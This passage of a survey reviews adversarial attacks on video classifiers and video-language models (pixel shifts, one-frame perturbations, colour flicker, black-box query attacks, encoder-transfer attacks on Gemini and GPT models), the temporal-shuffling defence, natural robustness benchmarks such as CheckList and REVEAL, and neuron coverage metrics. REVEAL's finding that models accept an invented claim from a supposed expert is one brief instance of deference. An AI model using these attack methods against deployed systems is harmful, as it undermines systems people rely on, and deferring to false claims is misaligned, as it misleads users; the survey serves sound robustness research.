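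A single frame lasts 33 or 40 milliseconds in playback. Hwang, Kim and colleagues showed 15 people pairs of original and perturbed videos and asked whether they noticed a difference. The participants reported a difference less often for these pairs than for pairs of identical videos. When they saw the same frames as still pictures, they spotted the larger perturbations easily.

DeepSAVA, an attack by Mu and colleagues, shifts pixels slightly as well as adding noise, so the frame looks as if the camera had shaken a little. It also searches for the most effective frame to perturb. With I3D as the target and only the first frame perturbed, noise alone fooled the model on 10.1% of UCF101 videos, shifts alone on 30.0% and the two together on 47.6%. Choosing the frame by search raised the combined rate to 99.9%.

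The same additions raised the fooling rate against the model with an LSTM only from 52.8% to 57.2%. Choosing the frame added one percentage point, because the search mostly picked frames near the start and the first frame was already a good choice. This is consistent with error propagation, since an early error has more steps to affect the output. The best position varied for the networks without recurrence.

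The evidence is less clear on whether Wei, Zhu and Su's own method depends on recurrence. Hwang, Kim and colleagues reran it on I3D and reported a fooling rate of 81%, lower than the rate of their one-frame attack at any strength. They attribute the gap to the method's reliance on propagation through an LSTM. Mu and colleagues reported only 10.1% for the same method on I3D, but the two teams used different data and settings, and Mu and colleagues stopped after 100 iterations. When they allowed 500 iterations and capped the $\ell_{2,1}$ norm instead, the rate rose to about 41%. A low fooling rate may therefore be due more to a short search than to any protection from the architecture.

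Of these results, only the persistence of the error through frames the attacker never touched and, probably, the advantage of attacking early frames depend on recurrence. In both types of network, perturbing a few frames, or even one, can change the label of a whole video.

### Flickering colour and attacks without the weights

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) changes every frame of a video by adding one colour offset to all its pixels, with a different offset for each frame. A 90-frame clip then needs only 270 numbers, compared with about 13.5 million for an attack that sets every pixel separately. The perturbation can resemble a change in the lighting. Two penalties limit the average size of the offsets and how abruptly they change between frames.

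A flicker made separately for each video fooled I3D on 100% of videos with an average offset of 1.0% of the pixel range, and fooled another 3D network, R(2+1)D, on 93.0% with an offset of 2.4%. A universal flicker, the same for every video, fooled I3D on 93.0% but needed an average offset of 15.5%. A version that did not need to be synchronised with the video reached 83.1%. Pony and colleagues also reproduced the attack in a real scene with a coloured LED bulb.

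Larger pixel changes were sometimes less visible than smaller ones. For a clip of someone juggling, a smooth flicker averaging 7.45% was less noticeable than an abrupt one averaging 2.97%. Viewers in Hwang, Kim and colleagues' test easily detected the flickering attack but missed the much larger changes to single frames.

Other attacks don't need the model's weights. In Wei, Chen and colleagues' *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019), the attacker sees only the top label and its probability. The attack takes a video of another class and moves the original towards it. The label must change somewhere along the way, because adding the full difference between the two would turn the original into the other video. The attack finds the shortest step in that direction that changes the label, then tries small random changes to the direction and moves towards those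 that shorten the step. To save queries, it leaves less important frames and the background unchanged.

The attack fooled both a 3D network and a model with an LSTM on 100% of the UCF101 videos tested. It needed a median of 12,940 queries for the 3D network and about 8,400 for the LSTM model, whereas TextFooler needed about 1,100 for a film review. Selecting frames saved less than the white-box results might suggest. On its own, it left only about three of the 16 frames unchanged for either model. In a small trial on the 3D network with no limit on the size of the change, the attack needed to alter fewer than three frames, but the average change in those frames doubled.

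### Shuffling the frames

*Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defence that reorders a clip's frames before classification. For each position in the new clip, it picks a random starting point nearby and copies a short run of frames from there. The model classifies ten such versions, and the defence combines the answers. The paper tests this against I-FGSM with ε = 4, on 1,900 Kinetics-400 clips that all four of its 3D networks had classified correctly.

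| Network | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, then shuffled | Clean, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 89.1% | 95.9% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 70.3% | 88.1% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 37.6% | 90.8% |

The defence works because the perturbation depends on frame order much more than the clean classification does. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues checked this by copying one attacked frame into every position of the clip. Each copy kept the perturbation made for that frame, but nearly all the copies were in the wrong position, and accuracy recovered to between 46% and 61%. X3D benefits less from shuffling because perturbations computed for one of its frames still work fairly well on neighbouring frames.

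*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark, found almost no benefit from shuffling. Across all the models tested, I-FGSM succeeded 93.0% of the time without a defence and 92.8% with shuffling. The benchmark allowed perturbations twice as large as Hwang, Zhang and colleagues had, used many more models, and let attacks query the defended model where possible. Access to the defended model may not be the main reason for the different result, because Hwang, Zhang and colleagues had also tried an attack designed to withstand random shuffling, and I3D still labelled 97.6% of the clips correctly. No one appears to have varied these conditions one at a time, so shuffling is best regarded as a defence that worked on certain 3D networks against fairly weak perturbations.

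The experiments on clean video are more informative about how the models work. When Hwang, Zhang and colleagues replaced every frame of a clip with a copy of a single frame, which removes all motion, the networks still classified 62–69% of the clips correctly. Shuffling the frames of the whole clip reduced accuracy less. A horse, a rider and a stable are usually enough to identify riding, regardless of frame order.

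That result reflects the data as much as the networks. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues also made artificial videos in which only the direction of movement determined which of eight labels was correct. Full shuffling reduced accuracy on these to 28.7%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Networks of this type can therefore learn to use order when the labels require it, but most Kinetics clips don't require it, just as most film reviews don't require a classifier to understand negation. High accuracy on such clips is therefore little evidence of how a network handles motion. These experiments also don't cover recurrent networks, in which a perturbed frame could disturb the state regardless of the frame's position after shuffling.

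### Transformers and video-language models

Video classifiers remain vulnerable when transformers replace recurrent and convolutional networks. Plinskiy and colleagues ran several attacks on 19 models, using 100 Kinetics clips. The average success rate was 62.0% against Video Swin, 66.1% against TimeSformer and 69.1% against VideoMAE, which are all transformers. Against convolutional networks, it ranged from 54.9% to 76.9%. UniFormerV2, the most accurate model on clean clips, had a rate of 68.9%. TAdaFormer, which adjusts how it combines frames for each clip, had the lowest rate, 49.5%.

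Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that the way a model combines frames matters more than whether it is a transformer. The overlap between the two groups supports the idea that being a transformer matters little. It is reasonable to guess that the way frames are combined matters, but the models also differ in size and training, and none of the comparisons changes only how frames are combined.

In *SVASTIN*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2024) also tested Wei, Zhu and Su's sparse attack on a transformer, MViT, requiring MViT to produce a chosen wrong label with over 90% confidence. The attack succeeded on all 400 videos from Kinetics and 91 of 101 from UCF101. However, they measured sparsity with the $\ell_{2,1}$ norm and did not report how many frames the attack changed, so the results do not show that changing one or a few frames is enough.

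Attackers may not need access to the final model, because many video systems build on an encoder whose weights anyone can download. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations that push the encoder's output away from its output on the unmodified video, without knowing what task the finished system performs. One such system, AdaTAD, finds and labels actions in long videos using a further-trained version of the VideoMAE encoder. Perturbations computed on VideoMAE reduced AdaTAD's score from 53.2 to 3.1 out of 100. With a different encoder and ε at 16, the attack also changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers to questions about actions, and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. Both models are well behind the strongest ones at the end of 2026.

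The part of Lu and colleagues' attack that disrupts consistency between neighbouring frames had only a small effect in their own breakdown, although they stress the importance of this disruption. The attack lowered the average score of four detectors from about 50 to 1.42 without that part and to 1.23 with it.

Sparse attacks face a different obstacle with video-language models, which answer questions about a clip in words. These models usually read only a small sample of the frames, and each model chooses its sample differently. *FMM-Attack* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) obtained wrong or garbled answers by perturbing a small fraction of frames. But *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that changes to particular frames may have no effect on a model that samples others. It trains a network to perturb all the frames and reports an average improvement of 22.8% over the best earlier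 attacks on seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0.

Even a change to every frame can lose its effect. According to *VidDoS* (2026), sampling and averaging dilute faint noise before it reaches the part of the model that writes the answer. Its attack therefore relies mainly on a concentrated patch. Work from October 2026 explores other ways to avoid this dilution. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) perturbs the regions that move between neighbouring frames in driving videos, and *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) optimises textures for use in physical scenes.

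One-frame tests of video-language models are hard to interpret because these models sample frames and may never receive the perturbed one. A recurrent classifier, by contrast, processes that frame and can carry the error forward. If a video-language model's answer stays the same, the tester has to check whether the model sampled the perturbed frame before counting the result as evidence of robustness.

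## Tests with natural changes to text and video

An attack searches for a change that makes the model fail, so its success rate is a poor measure of how well a classifier handles typing errors, fog or a bad network connection. To measure this, researchers choose the changes in advance, without looking at the model's output, and count the errors. They can also test for a fault that the attacks described so far cannot find, where the model keeps its answer after a change that ought to alter it.

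### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. The tester lists the capabilities a task requires, such as understanding vocabulary, negation and the order of events, then writes up to three types of test for each.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple new examples with known labels, produced in bulk from templates. The template for "I didn't love the food" generates every combination of a negation, a verb and a noun from set lists, and all the resulting sentences should be classified as negative. Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 76.4% of these sentences.

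An invariance test changes a detail of the input that should not affect the model's prediction. For example, in a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, the tester replaces "Cuba" with "Canada". The model fails if its label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. Google's service failed on 20.8% of tweets edited this way.

A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the sentiment more positive, so the model fails if its score rises by more than 0.1. Google's service failed 34.6% of these tests.

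Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled data because, like the distance oracle, they compare two answers from the same model. But a person has to decide how each kind of change should affect the answer, instead of relying on a radius.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers trained on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates:

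| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Invariance: swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
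| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

The negation results are the most informative. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the film reviews with a negation in its standard validation set, but it failed on 84.8% of the simple sentences that ended with one. This is further evidence that ordinary reviews barely test how a model handles negation.

The failure rates do not estimate how often users would see an error. Sentences from one template are nearly identical, so a single fault can produce a rate close to 100%, even though few real tweets have that form. Some of the rates are also unfair measures of the research models. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data had only positive and negative labels.

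CheckList seems to help people find faults. The team behind Microsoft's service, which already had its own tests for negation, spent about five hours with the method and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 practitioners spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those working unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, but the difference between the unaided group and the other two is large.

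*AutoTestForge* (2025) reports that researchers have since adapted the method to hate speech, translation, clinical text and 12 types of language, and that good templates are hard to design. A tester can easily generate more cases than anyone can check, and coverage metrics are one proposed way to choose among them.

### Typing errors and rewording in newer language models

*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies CheckList's invariance and directional changes to large language models. Other recent work has focused on typing errors and rewording.

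*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the sentiment tests. It tested 41 models of up to 9 billion parameters on sorting short requests, such as "Set an alarm for 7am", into categories. Mistral-7B-Instruct had the best average accuracy on clean text, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost the least accuracy to typing errors. The comparison used only one random set of errors, so the order might change with another.

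*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that typing errors in 20% of characters changed 16.0% of decisions by a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 8.0% by one with 4 billion and 6.0% by one with 9 billion. The kind of text mattered even more than the model's size. The smallest model changed 28% of its decisions on HANS, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but no more than 3% on descriptions of patients, where several clues point to the same answer. At a 20% error rate, about two thirds of five-letter words would contain at least one error, which is far more than in ordinary typing.

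Typing errors seem to harm classification less than they harm reasoning. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a 10% error rate barely affected the Qwen models on XNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another. At a 70% error rate, their score on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, fell from around 40 to around 27, while the OLMo models lost less than 10 points on XNLI.

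The effects are large enough to change comparisons between models. *Brittlebench* (2026) applied changes that preserve meaning to existing benchmarks and tested frontier and open-weight models on classification and other tasks. According to the summary in *perturber* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 12%, a single type of change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases, and phrasing explained up to half of the variance in a model's performance. *perturber* also notes that researchers usually write their own code for these changes, so robustness figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

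### Neighbouring frames

Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so they provide natural perturbations without editing. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, used this to test image classifiers, which label one frame at a time. They picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos and compared it with up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four trained reviewers removed the pairs that differed visibly or had a wrong label, about 19% of them all.

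They counted the model as correct on a group of frames only if it labelled every frame in the group correctly. If $N_k(a_i)$ is the set of frames within $k$ steps of frame $a_i$ that the reviewers judged similar to it, and $y_i$ is the correct label, the score is

$$
\mathrm{acc}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{b \in N_k(a_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(b) = y_i]
$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Over 45 classifiers, the median score was 16 percentage points below ordinary accuracy on one dataset and 10 points below on the other. The best classifiers still lost about 14 and 8 points.

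The measure counts a failure if the model misclassifies any of the neighbouring frames, so it magnifies rare mistakes, and a drop of 16 points does not mean that each frame is 16 points more likely to be misclassified. If a model had an independent 1% chance of error on each of 20 frames, it would fail on at least one of them 18% of the time. Errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, but the measure still has this effect. An earlier study of similar frames, which used a less strict measure, found a loss of only about 3%. Shankar and colleagues' result is best read as evidence that a classifier's label often changes within half a second of video. A video classifier that averages over frames would hide many of these changes, but they would affect a system that acts on each frame.

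### Fog, noise and lost packets

Two benchmarks test whole-video classifiers on artificial versions of common faults. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) applied 12 corruptions at five levels of severity to reduced versions of Kinetics and Something-Something. Their spatial corruptions depend on one frame at a time and include fog, rain, shot noise (the grain of low-light video) and changes in contrast, brightness or saturation. Their temporal corruptions depend on several frames: motion blur, two kinds of compression, bit errors, lost packets and a changed frame rate.

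On Kinetics, average accuracy under corruption was 11 to 16 points lower than on clean video for the eight main models. TimeSformer, the only transformer among them, fell from 82.2% to 71.4%, and a 3D ResNet-50 fell from 73.0% to 59.2%. Fog lowered accuracy by 22 to 31 points, much more than the average corruption. The table shows accuracy under each group of corruptions as a share of clean accuracy.

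| Model | Kinetics, spatial | Kinetics, temporal | Something-Something, spatial | Something-Something, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 75.5% | 88.1% | 75.9% | 81.8% |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.9% | 88.3% | 72.1% | 81.4% |
| SlowFast | 69.3% | 87.8% | 69.5% | 79.1% |
| TimeSformer | 83.0% | 90.9% | 79.0% | 85.2% |

Temporal corruptions did less harm than spatial ones on both datasets, but they did more harm on Something-Something than on Kinetics. Changing the frame rate lowered every model's accuracy by less than two points on Kinetics and by between 3.4 and 11.9 points on Something-Something. Rain, a spatial corruption by this definition, lowered one network's accuracy on Something-Something from 61.8% to 19.2%. Yi and colleagues suggest that rain also disturbs information about movement.

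Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, tested six models on four datasets with 18 types of change, each at five severities. Their temporal changes mostly alter the order or timing of frames by reversing, shuffling or freezing the clip, or by skipping frames. They put motion blur and compression in other groups, so their temporal results are a more direct test of whether a model uses order.

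On Kinetics, SlowFast kept 93% of its clean accuracy under these temporal changes but only 53% under noise. On Something-Something, it kept 48% under temporal changes and 22% under noise, while TimeSformer kept 78% and 59%. So changes to order barely reduce accuracy when the label can be recognised from the scene, but reduce it much more when the label depends on movement.

Some of the apparent failures on reversed Something-Something clips may be correct answers. Schiappa and colleagues point out that many of the dataset's actions become different actions when reversed. If a reversed clip of someone opening a box is still labelled "opening", a model that answers "closing" is marked wrong. The distance oracle has a similar problem when a tester deletes "not".

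Both studies found transformers generally more robust than convolutional networks, although the transformers also differed in size and training. Schiappa and colleagues collected 4,708 real clips showing familiar actions in unusual lighting, places or styles. The transformer they tested, MViT, was usually more robust on these than a convolutional network, but the convolutional network was more robust when both were trained on artificially changed video. Neither was reliably robust on the real clips, which is a reason not to treat artificial corruptions as a full substitute for varied footage.

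### REVEAL

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tested 12 video-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano, which are no longer close to the best available. Some tests change the video, and others put a false claim in the question.

In one test with changed video, the researchers rearranged the steps in cooking clips and asked which action came first or last, or what order the steps came in. They also replaced clips with black frames, where the correct answer was that the video did not show enough to tell. In another test, they removed an action and asked for the sequence that remained. All of these questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. In a separate test, which has no chance level, they asked models to describe clips and report anything odd, and another language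 model graded the answers.

| Change to the video | Chance | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps reordered | 25% | 94.9% | 69.1% | 24.5% | 16.0% |
| All frames black | 25% | 100% | 9.3% | 56.8% | 14.9% |
| One action removed | 25% | 82.0% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 40.0% |
| Noticing noise, colour shifts or added objects | none | 93.0% | 91.3% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
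| Noticing shuffled, cut, mixed or reversed footage | none | 97.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 2.8% |

Scores below chance suggest that a model is making a consistent error rather than guessing. In the cooking tests, 56–70% of each model's errors matched the usual order of the recipe, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. A model that puts "serve" last by default can answer correctly on an ordinary clip without using what happens in it.

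Sethuraman and colleagues also tested whether the internal activations of one Qwen model showed if a clip was reversed. A simple classifier trained on the output of the vision encoder could tell forward from reversed video 73.1% of the time. When trained on the later layers of the language model, its accuracy was only 51–53%, close to chance (50%). The two measurements used different kinds of input, but accuracy also fell within the language model itself, from about 67% in the early layers. The model apparently encodes the direction of the video and then loses or stops using that information.

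The misleading questions left the video unchanged, so their results concern the question's wording and shouldn't count as evidence of sensitivity to changes in video. The user claimed to be a video expert, described something that did not happen and asked whether it was true. People rejected 89.6% of these claims, and guessing would reject 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%, GPT-5-nano 48.1% and the other nine models between 25.5% and 41.0%. The benchmark has no matching set of true claims, as Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge, so the low scores could reflect deference to the supposed expert or a general tendency to answer "yes".

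REVEAL's changes to video include edited footage and blank recordings, which are common in practice, and reversed clips, which few people submit. Reversed clips are useful mainly because what they show differs from what usually happens.

### Natural failures and worst-case failures

None of these studies measured how often each change occurs in practice. Yi and colleagues define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions as they occur in the real world, but their benchmark has to weight its 12 corruptions equally. How often a change occurs can matter more than how much it lowers accuracy. TimeSformer's accuracy is 82.2% on clean clips and 55.3% on foggy ones. If 2% of clips were foggy and the rest clean, its overall accuracy would be 81.7%. At a coastal site where half the clips were foggy, it would be under 69%.

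Shankar and colleagues note that adversarial changes to pixels are unlikely to arise by accident. The distinction between adversarial and natural changes is less clear for text, because people make typing errors and choose different synonyms. However, the particular combination of changes that fools a model rarely occurs by accident. In the TextBugger experiments, random changes almost never flipped the label of a film review, while the attack usually did.

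Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, isolated one reason for this gap. In text given to six small language models, they replaced the same words or word fragments either at random or with substitutes chosen using the gradient. The chosen replacements made the text harder for every model to predict. With up to 5% of the text replaced, GPT-2's average prediction error (negative log-likelihood) rose from 3.92 to 4.81 with random replacements and to 5.38 with chosen ones. With up to 30% replaced, the chosen replacements also moved GPT-2's internal values further from those for the original text. A tester who uses only random changes will therefore miss some of a model's worst behaviour, even when changing the same parts of the text.

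Robustness to pixel attacks carries over only weakly to natural changes, at least in image classifiers. Shankar and colleagues tested a network trained to resist such attacks. On their first dataset, its accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on neighbouring frames, compared with 15.0 for an ordinary network. However, its accuracy on the original frames was only 54.3%, compared with 67.5% for the ordinary network. Training on noise or blur did not help substantially either.

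Robustness to one natural change may not even carry over to another. When Yi and colleagues trained a 3D network with random noise, its accuracy on Kinetics clips with shot noise rose from 47.7% to 61.9%, but its accuracy fell on 10 of the 12 corruptions, including from 40.5% to 28.7% in fog. There is less evidence on whether natural robustness protects against attacks. Transformers did well in both corruption benchmarks, but Plinskiy and colleagues found that attack success rates for transformers overlapped with those for convolutional networks. This is only indirect evidence, because the studies used different models and settings.

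Natural tests can also expose behaviour that small-change attacks miss. Fog alters a picture far more than an attack limited to a few pixel levels, and CheckList's sentences need not resemble anything in the test set. Small-change attacks also succeed only when the label changes, so they cannot detect a model that wrongly keeps the same answer, such as one that ignores "but it wasn't" at the end of a sentence or gives the usual cooking order for a rearranged clip.

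Worst-case testing is most justified when someone benefits from an error. A spammer can try thousands of misspellings and keep the one that gets through, so it hardly matters that the filter catches most of them. Ribeiro and colleagues say that CheckList does not cover worst-case security problems, so a filter could pass every CheckList test and still be easy to evade.

For a system with no likely attacker, more of the testing budget should go to common changes. A company that sorts customer messages gains more from fixing errors on negation than from resisting a word combination that no customer will write. Even for common changes, the average error rate may be the wrong measure. An error on one frame in 20 is tolerable in a service that labels whole clips, but not in a vehicle that brakes in response to a single frame.

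## How neuron coverage metrics are computed

Each layer of a network consists of neurons, which each combine numbers from the previous layer into one output number. To compute a coverage metric, a tester runs the test suite and records every neuron's output for every input.

The tester partly decides what counts as a neuron. In a transformer, Ren and colleagues counted the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules but not the query, key and value vectors that attention uses internally. A recurrent network reuses the same layer at every word, so the tester can first unroll it and count the same unit separately at each word. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, unrolled an LSTM for film reviews into 129 layers with 32,769 neurons. Other researchers have built metrics on the recurrent state.

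### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage, the first metric of this kind. A neuron is active for an input if its output exceeds a threshold $t$. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the test suite and $o_n(x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, neuron coverage is

$$
\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\; o_n(x) > t\}|}{|N|}
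$$

The formula in *DeepXplore* counts a neuron as covered only if it is active for all inputs, but the paper's text makes clear that one input is enough, and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines coverage that way. Coverage rises when a neuron passes the activation threshold for the first time. The metric needs no training data.

Pei and colleagues compare neurons to the statements of a program, since a neuron with an output of zero has no influence on the next layer. Their experiments also confirmed that code coverage reveals little about a network. Ten randomly chosen test inputs ran 100% of the code in all 15 networks, but activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network and at most 1.5% in the three that classified photographs. The content of the input partly determined which neurons were active. In a 268-neuron network that read handwritten digits, two images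 of the same digit shared about 74 of their 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared about 46.

The comparison with program statements works best when the threshold is zero. The code-coverage experiment used a threshold of 0.75, so a neuron with an output of 0.7 counts as inactive even though it still affects the next layer. Pei and colleagues also rescaled the outputs within some layers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The strongest neuron in such a layer then passes the threshold for every input, however weak its original output, so the metric measures how strong a neuron is compared with others in its layer.

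### Ranges taken from training data

A single threshold also treats outputs of 1 and 100 alike if both exceed it. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) proposed metrics that distinguish more levels of output. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. Outputs between these limits count as the neuron's main behaviour, and outputs beyond them count as corner cases.

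For k-multisection coverage, the tester cuts each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections, $S^n_1$ to $S^n_k$, and counts the sections that contain at least one test output:

$$
\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \exists x \in T,\; o_n(x) \in S^n_i\}|}{k\,|N|}
$$

Two other metrics count corner cases. Let $U$ be the set of neurons whose output goes above $\mathrm{high}_n$ for at least one test input, and $L$ the set whose output goes below $\mathrm{low}_n$. Boundary coverage and strong-activation coverage are

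$$
\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2\,|N|}, \qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}
$$

Ma and colleagues also defined top-$k$ coverage, which counts the neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one input. It requires no training data.

The settings and the size of the test suite strongly affect the results. Each input can fill only one section per neuron, so 5,000 inputs can fill at most half of a neuron's 10,000 sections. Ma and colleagues tested 5,000 photographs with 10,000 sections per neuron and reported 13.5% coverage for one network and 22.8% for another. With 1,000 sections, the same images reached 32.2% and 43.0%. Boundary coverage also depends heavily on where the limits are set. On one digit classifier, it fell from 9.1% to 0.7% when Ma and colleagues widened each neuron's range by half a standard deviation at both ends.

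Some conditions are also impossible to meet. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. If a ReLU neuron's lowest output on the training data was zero, no input can produce a lower one. Boundary coverage in a network made entirely of such neurons cannot exceed 50%, although the formula's nominal maximum is 100%.

### An example with three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and the table below shows their output ranges on the training data. The tester runs inputs 1 to 3 and then adds input 4, for which A's output is above its training range.

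| | A (range 0 to 4) | B (range 0 to 8) | C (range −2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Input 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Input 3 | 2.2 | 7.0 | −1.2 |
| Input 4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.8 |

With a threshold of 0, the first three inputs activate A and B but not C, so neuron coverage is 2/3. For multisection coverage with $k = 4$, A's sections are 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and its outputs fall in the first and third. B's outputs fall in three of its sections and C's in two, so multisection coverage is 7/12. No output lies outside its neuron's range, so the two corner-case metrics are zero.

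| Metric | Inputs 1 to 3 | With input 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Multisection coverage, 4 sections | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| Boundary coverage | 0/6 | 1/6 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Top-1 coverage | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Input 4 changes only boundary and strong-activation coverage. A was already active, its new output falls outside every section, and the values of B and C fall in sections that earlier inputs had filled. With a threshold of 4.5, input 4 would also have raised neuron coverage from 1/3 to 2/3. Suppose a fifth input pushed A to 50 while B and C stayed as they were for input 4. Top-1 coverage would rise to 2/3, because A would be the most active neuron for the first time. Boundary and strong-activation coverage would not change, because A has already exceeded its range.

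### Sign-sign coverage

The metrics above check each neuron separately or rank it within its layer. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, proposed metrics for how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. They adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed and avionics guidance requires for the most critical software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Take the decision "($a > 3$ or $b = 0$) and $c \neq 4$". Suppose two tests both set $b$ to 1 and $c$ to 5, but the first sets $a$ to 4 and the second sets it to 2. Only the condition $a > 3$ changes between the tests, and the decision changes from true to false.

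In sign-sign coverage, a neuron $p$ acts as the condition and a neuron $q$ in the next layer as the decision. The sign $s_n(x)$ is positive if the neuron's value before ReLU is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Two test inputs $x$ and $x'$ cover the pair $(p, q)$ if

$$
s_p(x) \neq s_p(x'), \qquad s_q(x) \neq s_q(x'), \qquad s_m(x) = s_m(x') \;\text{ for every other neuron } m \text{ in } p\text{'s layer}
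$$

The metric is the share of all such pairs that the test suite covers. It rises when two inputs produce the required sign changes for a new pair, and it needs no training data. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, except for outputs of exactly zero, because $q$ must have a positive sign for one of the two inputs.

Sun and colleagues say this provides evidence that $p$ independently affects $q$, but in their own example a different neuron causes $q$ to change sign. The first layer's values are 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for one input and −1, 2 and −1 for another. Only the first neuron changes sign, and a neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14, so the two inputs cover the pair. The −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, whose value rises from 0 to 2 and is multiplied by a weight of −7. If only the first neuron had changed, the next-layer neuron's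 value would have been 0, which counts as positive. The definition fixes the other neurons' signs but lets their values vary, so it does not isolate the effect of one neuron as MC/DC does for true-or-false conditions.

Sun and colleagues defined three variants in which a large enough change in value can replace a change of sign in one or both neurons. The tester decides how large the change must be. All four metrics require a lot of computation on large networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reduces the computation by applying the conditions to groups of neurons. Ren and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their tests on transformers because the computation it requires grows with the square of both the number of inputs and the number of neurons.

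### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage measures how far a network's response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data. The tester records the neuron outputs for the input and reduces the difference to one number, the surprise value. Yuan and colleagues describe three versions. The first estimates how likely the outputs are, based on the outputs for the training data. The second uses a ratio of distances to training examples. The third uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the outputs usually vary and correlate within a class.

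Surprise values have no fixed upper limit, so the tester chooses a maximum $V$ and cuts the range from 0 to $V$ into $m$ equal buckets, $B_1$ to $B_m$. If $s(x)$ is the surprise value of input $x$, the metric is

$$
\mathrm{SC}(T) = \frac{|\{i : \exists x \in T,\; s(x) \in B_i\}|}{m}
$$

With a maximum of 10 and five buckets, inputs with values of 0.7, 1.5, 3.2 and 9.1 fill three buckets and give 60% coverage. An input with a value of 12 adds no coverage because it exceeds the maximum. Two inputs that differ from the training data by the same amount fall in the same bucket, even if they differ from it in unrelated ways.

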